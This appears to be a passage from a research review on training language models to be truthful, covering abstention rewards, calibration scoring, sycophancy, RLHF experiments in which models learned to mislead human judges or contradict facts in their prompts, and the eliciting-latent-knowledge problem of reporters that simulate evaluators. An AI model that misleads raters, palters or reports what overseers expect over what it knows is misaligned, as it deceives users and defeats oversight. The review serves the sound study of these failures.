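To find the unknown questions, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled it "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. That is a very lenient definition of knowledge. A model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 50% chance of hitting the right date at least once in 256 tries, and R-Tuning would train it to state that date. So the imitation data taught the model to answer even when its chance of being right was near zero, while the reward favoured answering only when that chance was above 50%. A fairer test would relabel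 every question that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

The same problem affects their comparison with DPO, which used the 256-sample labels to build its preference pairs. With retrieved documents, the DPO-trained Llama gave false answers 51.1% of the time on average, against 18.8% for TruthRL. Repeating DPO with fresh samples reduced the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

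TruthRL doesn't need the labels. Wei and colleagues tried adding them to the ternary reward, with +1 for abstaining on an unknown question, and the average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that labels made before training become outdated as the model changes. GRPO avoids this because it samples each group of answers from the current model. This is an advantage of reward training, but the experiments don't show how much of R-Tuning's disadvantage comes from outdated labels and how much from the lenient threshold.

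### Do the abstentions follow what the model knows?

If training had found the best policy, changing the reward for abstaining should move the threshold by a predictable amount. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold in theory | False | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
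| +0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% added 9.7 percentage points of abstentions and removed 6.1 points of correct answers. The model would therefore have answered about 63% of the additional skipped questions correctly, which is within the predicted range of 50 to 75%. The step from 25% to 50% fits less well, because the answers it removed were right only 13% of the time, below the predicted 25 to 50%. These are rough checks, because the three models came from separate training runs and may differ in more than their thresholds. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate values reduce accuracy only slightly, particularly in larger models.

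TruthRL also abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, and gave false answers to the other 15.5%. The imitation model and the one trained on the binary reward gave false answers to nearly all of these questions. A model that always abstained would do better than TruthRL on this subset, so the result is informative only together with TruthRL's accuracy on all CRAG questions, which was 56.6%.

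A second test used questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" False answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose by only four points, so most of the improvement came from the model choosing the right option more often.

The transfer results are better evidence that the model learned something general about its own ability. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems unlike the training questions, TruthRL answered 84.6% correctly and abstained on 2.7%, while R-Tuning abstained on 91.3%. The original model could solve most of these problems, since prompting alone got 83.0%. R-Tuning may have taught it to say "I don't know" even to problems it could still solve, or it may have damaged the ability itself, since plain imitation also reduced accuracy to 16.3%. R-Tuning and plain imitation both trained on reference answers. When Wei and colleagues trained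 the model to imitate its own worked reasoning instead, it still got 79.5% right, which suggests that the loss came more from the training text than from imitation.

The threshold transferred less well than one might expect from the mathematics result. On MuSiQue without documents, the TruthRL version of Llama gave 16.0% false answers and 8.2% correct ones. It was right about a third of the time when it answered, but its reward favored answering only when the chance of being correct was above one half, so it would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

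Stronger models gained less from TruthRL. On CRAG, it reduced false answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. Averaged over the four benchmarks, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained this way gave fewer false answers than GPT-5 (21.0% against 28.3%), but GPT-5 had the higher score because it got more questions right.

### How much depends on the grader?

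Wei and colleagues had a language model judge the answers during training, so their models could have learned that judge's quirks. When they graded the CRAG answers with three language models, the share of false answers stayed between 18.2% and 20.2%. This is reassuring, although the three judges may make some of the same mistakes.

Replacing the judge in training with a simple rule had a much larger effect. The model abstained on about 96% of the questions and gave essentially no correct answers. The likely reason is that the rule rejects many correct answers worded differently from the reference. Even a correct answer would then have less than an even chance of earning the reward, so the model does best by abstaining. A judge that is too lenient would cause the opposite problem and reward bluffing.

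Even an accurate judge checks only whether the answer is right. One question in *TruthRL* is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model searched its documents, found no mention of a win and answered zero. The judge marked this correct, because she has been nominated twice and never won. But by the same reasoning, the model would have answered zero for a singer who had won, if the documents didn't mention it.

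Wei and colleagues also had a judge rate the reasoning behind the answers. The TruthRL reward raised the reasoning score from 50.2 to 56.6 without scoring the reasoning directly. Adding an explicit reward for reasoning raised the score to 59.1 at best and slightly reduced truthfulness.

### Rewarding the stated confidence

An alternative to rewarding abstention is to have the model answer every question and state how sure it is. The reward then has to make the true probability the best number to state. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong), where lower is better. If the true probability of being correct is p, the expected score is

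$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p\,(1-p)$$

The model's choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p, so overstating or understating its confidence makes the score worse.

The Brier score can't serve as the whole reward, though. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual point for correctness. They call the method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The expected reward works out to

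$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by giving the answer with the highest probability of being correct and stating that probability as its confidence. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct then earns 0.81 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score also makes q = p the best choice, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the deliberately wrong answer. The wrong answer would earn more whenever p was below about 65%.

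Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the passages needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. They then tested the same models on six other datasets:

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
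|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.37, exactly the error measured after training on the correctness reward. The match on the other datasets is just as close. The model trained only for correctness therefore seems to have claimed near-certainty about almost everything. Its reward did not score stated confidence, so overconfidence carried no penalty.

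RLCR's error of 0.03 is impressive but easy to overrate, because a model that gave 62% confidence to every answer would also be calibrated. Its Brier score would have been about 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. A better measure is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 69% for RLCR and 50%, no better than chance, for the correctness reward. RLCR's stated confidence therefore carries some information about the particular answer, but only a moderate amount. Some of that information may come from whether a passage is missing, which a model can detect without using its own knowledge.

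Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09. But the RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar datasets. Its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question could also add up to more than 100%.

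Wei and colleagues object that a model trained this way still answers every question, so it gives false answers about things it doesn't know. That is true, but a false answer marked "5% sure" can be honest, and readers can apply their own threshold to the number. Applying their own threshold is harder with a bare "I don't know", because readers learn only that the model's confidence fell below whatever threshold its developers chose.

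### Rewards for long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, so a model can learn little about which ones to drop from a single verdict on the whole text. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to build preference data for this problem. They split a model's answers into separate claims, scored the claims, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more factual answer of a pair. One way of scoring compared the claims with a reference text. The other needed no reference and used the model's confidence in each claim, estimated by repeated sampling. The second method requires fewer resources, but it would give a high score to a myth that the model repeats consistently.

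The way claim scores are combined also affects which claims the model should include. If each correct claim adds 1 point and each false one subtracts c, the model should include a claim when its probability of being true exceeds c/(1 + c), as with a short answer. If the reward is instead the percentage of claims that are correct, an extra claim helps only when it is more likely to be true than the average of the others. Suppose a biography has ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true. Adding an eleventh at 90% gains an expected 0.8 points under the first reward with c = 1, but lowers the expected percentage under the second from 95% to 94.5%. Maximising the expected percentage would leave only the safest claim in the biography. Any claim-level reward therefore needs some way to credit informativeness, which is also why TruthfulQA's judges had to mark it separately.

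### Does rewarding correctness alone make false answers more common?

Many recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were trained largely on correctness rewards. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how such training affects whether a model declines to answer. They trained four small models with PPO on competition mathematics, then tested them on problems with no answer. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and we are given the average of the rest. The original version said the numbers start at 1. Without that condition the problem has no unique solution, but a trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

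Correctness training cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. After it, the four models declined between 0% and 8% of the unanswerable problems in one test set. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of the models declined about 80% or more of the same test problems. The fourth and smallest model declined only 4%. Accuracy fell by at most five points on four of the five ordinary mathematics benchmarks, and by up to ten on the fifth, which has just 40 problems.

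This reward teaches the model to recognize unanswerable problems, which is narrower than admitting ignorance. "I don't know" earns a point only if the problem has no answer, and earns nothing on a solvable problem that is too hard for the model. The best policy is therefore to answer whenever the chance of being right is greater than the chance that the problem is unanswerable. If the model can tell that a problem is solvable, it should guess even when it has almost no idea of the solution. A manual check also found that about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable, so the training probably rewarded some unjustified refusals.

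The models trained on mathematics also declined many more unanswerable factual questions, as many as 99% for one of them. They may have learned a general skill, or they may have become reluctant to answer factual questions at all. The ordinary benchmarks in the main results are all mathematical, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

The binary-reward results in *TruthRL* give a more direct comparison, because they measure false answers to ordinary factual questions. Without documents, Llama gave more false answers after training, but also more correct ones. With documents, its false answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7%, because training made it much better at finding the right answer. Abstention almost disappeared in both cases. Correctness training therefore reliably removes "I don't know", but whether the total number of false answers rises depends on how much ability the model gains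 from the training.

Comparisons between commercial models are less useful for this question because the models differ in many other ways. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, for example, found fabricated or inaccurate information in 61% of cases for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 32% for the older GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of the four models tested, at 11%.

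### How do deployed models score when errors cost points?

In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the consistency safeguard when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9. Each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, even though it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. The models did abstain more as the confidence threshold rose, so they responded to the instruction, but they were too confident to follow it properly.

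Newer models have replaced these four. The blog Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for three of them on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark, which deducts points for wrong answers. It lists a "hallucination rate" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of the questions correctly, so these rates can't be shares of all questions. If they are shares of the questions that a model failed to get right, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and neither a right nor a wrong answer to only about 6%. It would then score +20 at a penalty of 1 and −54 at a penalty of 3.

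## What do models learn when the reward comes from people's judgement?

TruthRL needs a reference answer for every question. Most requests to a chatbot have none, so developers often turn to RLHF. They usually fit its reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

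Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. With enough comparisons, an answer that 70% of raters prefer to its rival scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whether raters prefer the answer because it is true, because they share its mistake or because it sounds confident.

If the village schoolteacher in the earlier example was born in 1836, the answer "She was born in 1847" is false and "Probably in the 1830s, but I'm not certain" is true. The raters can't look her up, and 70% of them prefer the false answer because it is direct. If the model gave the false answer 30% of the time before reward training and the true one 70%, the best policy gives the false answer 50% of the time with β = 1 and 93% of the time with β = 0.25.

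Now suppose some raters can check the answers and always choose the true one. The true answer scores higher than the false one once more than two-sevenths of the raters (29%) can check. If half can, the best policy with β = 0.25 gives the false answer only 3.5% of the time. The share of raters who can check can therefore greatly affect how truthful the trained model is.

### Early results from InstructGPT and GPT-4

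InstructGPT, the first prominent model trained this way, was more truthful than its predecessor, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it still invented facts, missed false premises in questions and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

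Those comparisons are with GPT-3, which had neither imitation nor reward training, so they don't show what training on the labellers' preferences added. The labellers also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly knew fewer facts, so the labellers must have preferred it largely for other reasons, such as how well it followed instructions.

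GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's histograms, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the same plots to illustrate a trade-off in which post-training reduces false answers but increases calibration error. The plots cover only the choice between options A to D, so they are weak evidence about confidence in free text.

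The reward objective can produce overconfidence even if the reward model adds no new information. Suppose the language model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, which matches its chance of being correct, and the reward model favours that answer by the same log-odds. Training with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 raises the probability to 84%, and β = 0.25 raises it to about 99%, although the answer is no more likely to be correct.

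Preference training isn't the only source of overconfidence. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretraining through imitation and DPO to release. The released models typically gave their chosen option a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. In the OLMo-2 family, the chosen option's lead over the runner-up grew at every stage, including imitation.

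### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or seek their approval at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even adding "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%.

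Another of their tests separates sycophancy from ignorance. The researchers took 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis while naming the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the error without correcting it. Since they could name the right poet when asked, this looks more like a human-predicting policy than a gap in knowledge, though it is still only evidence about behaviour. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that such studies do not evaluate how people perceive the answers, even though the concept of sycophancy is about people.

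To see whether raters reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a regression to predict from these labels which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. When they optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

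Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it should increase. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability p before reward training. In the notation used here, the best policy changes that probability by

$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{M_{\text{agree}}-M_{\text{correct}}}{Z}$$

M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises if M_agree is larger than M_correct. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the model almost never agrees initially. For example, with β = 0.25, a reward gap of 0.85 raises the chance of agreeing from 30% to 93%, but from 0.1% to only about 3%.

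Because the average is over exp(r/β), a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. So a reward model that prefers corrections on average can still increase sycophancy if training is strong enough.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions that contained a user's mistake and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of questions.

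They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person is more likely to believe any mistake it contains. They didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to distinguish hired raters from users who click a thumbs-up.

### Is preference training to blame for sycophancy?

Yao and colleagues found that language models defer somewhat to people's stated opinions before any fine-tuning. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front of a multiple-choice question and measured how much it raised the log-odds of B. The log-odds rose in every pretrained model, and they rose more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Such deference isn't clearly a fault, because an expert's opinion is evidence.

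A model changes its answer only if the claim shifts the log-odds by at least the original answer's lead. Post-training gave models larger leads, so they changed their answers less often than their pretrained versions did, even though they gave the claim no less weight. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be overconfident, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

The results were different when the researchers challenged each model's answer by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the imitation-trained version gave in most, and DPO reduced the problem. OLMo-2 gave in more after each stage of imitation training, DPO and final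 training. So imitation training can also teach a model to give in, and preference training doesn't always make the problem worse.

When the user's reply named another answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of questions. The OLMo-2 versions always gave up even their firmest answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up nearly all its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, which is closer to how a model should respond to weak evidence. These tests recorded only a single answer letter, so they don't show how models behave when they reason before replying.

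### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether people became worse at spotting a model's errors after it had been through preference training. In one task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. The coding model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

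They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes each and access to the passage, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each. The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their work more often:

| | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
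| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The judges used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than they had before the model was trained, so the errors didn't come from reduced effort. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to read.

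Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training practice. Other researchers later examined the published code and disagreed. During training, the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, which left too little to answer most questions. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. When the researchers reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

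They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a model that could handle longer text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they put the cuts back but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text mattered a great deal but doesn't fully explain the original result. The critics repeated only one of the three experiments, and did so without human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect.

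The critics don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, or that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. The original team replied that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story imitates raters who don't have time to check it.

The critique seems right that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in well-built training. The measurements of human judges still hold for the models the team trained, and they show what can happen when a grader can't check an answer. But the question-answering model usually lacked the information to determine the answer too, so it had little correct information to withhold and instead learned to produce persuasive arguments for guesses.

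### Claims that contradict what the model was told

Hiding knowledge is easier to study when the researchers supply the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used a simulated shop in which an assistant could see a product's features and the customer could see only its price. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted:

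| What the assistant was told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so 73% of the assistant's positive claims before RLHF were supported by what it had been told, compared with only 39% afterwards.

To test whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues asked it about them in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They defined a "Bullshit Index" as

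$$1 - |\,\mathrm{corr}(p, y)\,|$$

where p is the model's probability that a statement is true and y is 1 if the model asserts it to the customer and 0 if it denies it. The index is near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. It is near 0 for a sincere model, but also for one that systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes, so the sign of the correlation has to separate those two. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model mostly still represented the facts but had become less committed to reporting them.

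This is stronger evidence of dishonesty than the passage experiment provides, because the model had the relevant fact in its prompt and often stated the opposite. However, the set-up made the problem unusually likely, since the reward depended on customers who couldn't check the claims. Multiple-choice probabilities are also only a rough measure of what the model believes.

The model also paltered more, saying true things to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A truthfulness test that checks each statement separately can miss this. In the shop, paltering became 57.8% more frequent, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, its frequency rose by only about 8%. The frequency figures are less certain than those in the table, because a language model did the labelling and human labellers barely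 agreed with one another about such categories.

### Rewards trained on true and false statements

Training a reward model on factual labels instead of people's opinions removes the raters' mistakes, but the model can still learn to reward something that merely accompanies truth. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning political statements on matched topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

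The researchers had removed the small amount of explicitly political material from the training data. They also checked whether wording could explain the bias by training a simple model that saw only short sequences of words. This model showed a similar bias on the everyday facts but no clear relationship on the other three datasets. The direction of the bias depended on the topic, with left-leaning statements doing better on climate and labour unions and right-leaning ones doing better on taxation.

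Some of one side's political statements may make more accurate factual claims, particularly about climate, but that can't easily explain a preference on matters of value. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and they did not train a language model on these rewards. Even so, accurate labels evidently don't guarantee that a reward model will score only truth when it is applied to statements that differ from its training data.

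### Better-informed graders and other remedies

The best-supported remedy is to give the grader a way to check answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Accuracy also rose in the critics' rerun once both the model and the grader had the full text of the story. In the TruthRL comparison, training with a judge that had reference answers produced far fewer false answers than RLHF, though that reward also favoured abstaining over answering wrongly.

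An easier option is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues gave the Claude 2 reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly requests truthful answers. Using this version to choose the best of several answers gave more truthful results than using the ordinary one. The reward model therefore contained some information about truth that its usual scores didn't fully reflect. But the change adds no facts, so it can't help with a mistake that the reward model also makes.

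Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \ln\frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers, but they didn't train a model with their own penalty. The penalty returns agreement only to its level before reward training, so it would leave in place any deference the model learned from pretraining or imitation. It also applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so someone still has to know the correct answer.

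## Why does good behaviour in training not show which policy was learned?

Developers could try to avoid graders' mistakes by training only on questions that people answer reliably, then hope that the model answers harder questions just as truthfully. Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, explains why this might fail. He imagines a model that takes in a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next. The "intended" model (the honest policy, in this report's terms) works out what will happen and puts it into words. The "instrumental" model (the human-predicting policy) also works this out, but then predicts what the people labelling the data would say about it and gives that answer.

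Suppose someone is going to blackmail Alice in a way that no labeller would notice. The honest policy reports the blackmail if asked, and the human-predicting policy denies it. The two policies give the same answers to questions that the labellers get right, so we can't tell them apart by asking more questions of that kind.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Suppose the training set has 1,000 yes/no questions and the labellers get 30 of them wrong in a way the model can predict, perhaps because they believe the arthritis myth and others like it. The honest policy matches 970 labels, while the human-predicting policy can match all 1,000. With perfect labels, both match all 1,000, so the data favour neither.

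The size of this advantage can be worked out in bits, where a 50:50 guess costs one bit of loss. On the flawed labels, the honest policy does best by giving its answers 97% probability, which costs on average

$$-0.97\log_2 0.97 - 0.03\log_2 0.03 \approx 0.194$$

bits per question, or 194 bits in total. A perfect predictor of the labellers loses nothing. As a rough model, suppose that training trades one bit of loss against one bit of complexity. An honest policy that was 1,000 bits simpler would then still lose to the human-predicting policy once the training set had more than about 5,100 questions. Christiano's general point is that even a small advantage in fit decides the matter if the dataset is large enough.

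This only works if the errors follow a pattern. If the 30 wrong labels were random, the model could match them only by memorising them, and a list of which 30 questions were wrong takes about 191 bits, which uses up nearly all of the saving. Random errors therefore do much less harm here than misconceptions that the labellers share.

Imitation training can favour the human-predicting policy even when every label is true. Most facts have several correct wordings, and the model has to predict the one the labeller chose. This is easier if it has a good model of how the labeller thinks.

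### Rewards have the same problem

The argument also holds when the model doesn't copy answers. If a grader instead gives one point for every answer they believe is correct, the honest policy earns 970 points and the human-predicting policy earns 1,000. Scoring the model's stated confidence doesn't help, because the model then does best by stating the chance that the grader will approve.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about an evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may still produce an agent that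 simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might label code snippets without error. A model trained on those labels could learn to predict whether code works, or whether the engineer would say it works. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The result for perfect feedback shows that behaviour alone can't guarantee which policy was learned. It doesn't show that the simulator is likely, because real training methods are more likely to produce some policies than others that score equally well. The result for mistaken feedback is stronger, but it applies to perfect optimisers, which real models only approximate. Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer as the model's single best guess, so their theorems don't cover abstention or stated confidence.

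### What decides between policies that fit equally well?

Which policy is learned depends partly on simplicity, because training tends to find simple rules more easily than complicated ones. Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. Both policies need the same model of the world, which takes, say, a trillion bits to specify. The honest policy also needs 10,000 bits of rules for translating its internal concepts into language. The human-predicting policy needs only 1,000 extra bits, because a good model of the world already predicts what people would say and the policy just has to look up that prediction. If each extra bit halved a policy's prior probability, the human-predicting policy would start out 2^9,000 times as probable as the honest one. Swapping the two numbers would favour the honest policy just as strongly, so much depends on which translation is simpler.

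Which policy the model learns also depends on the computation already in it. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write, so much of the computation needed to predict labellers exists before fine-tuning starts. But the same model can often give the textbook answer when prompted for it, so some of the computation needed for honest answers exists too.

The order in which the model learns policies could also matter, because gradient descent, the method that adjusts the model's parameters, pushes hardest where the model still does badly. In imitation training on a yes/no question, the push on the log-odds of the labelled answer is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The push is 0.5 if the model is guessing and 0.01 if it is 99% sure of the labelled answer. If the model learns to answer honestly first, only the 30 wrong labels still push strongly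 for a change, but if it learns to predict the labellers first, almost nothing pushes it towards honesty. Training could therefore end with a policy because the model learned it early, even if another is simpler overall.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed the problem with a story about an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond. To predict that video, the AI seemingly has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

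The proposed solution is to add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the machinery and any tampering is obvious. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- The direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. If the AI represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
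- The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

If the AI later finds a way of tampering that no person could detect, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

ARC considered many ways to favour the translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains several of them for general readers. In one, a skilled operator stages thefts that fool ordinary viewers, then labels them as thefts. This penalises a reporter that simulates ordinary viewers, but not one that simulates the operator, and a clever enough plan would fool her too.

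Another approach is to penalise complexity. The translator ought to be simpler than the simulator, since the AI has already located the diamond, whereas the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the AI represents the room atom by atom, the translator could be more complex than the simulator.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later idea that uses pairs of situations with identical video, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would penalize a pure simulator, but a reporter could also give different answers because of some irrelevant detail in the AI's computation.

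ARC looks for any plausible case in which a method fails, however unlikely. Its counterexamples therefore show that these methods might fail, but not that trained models usually become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

### Christiano's remedies and Hubinger's objections

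Before the vault report, Christiano had proposed a way to remove the human-predicting policy's advantage in simplicity. The model would have two outputs, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers. Training would settle its parameters in two stages:

1. Specify both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
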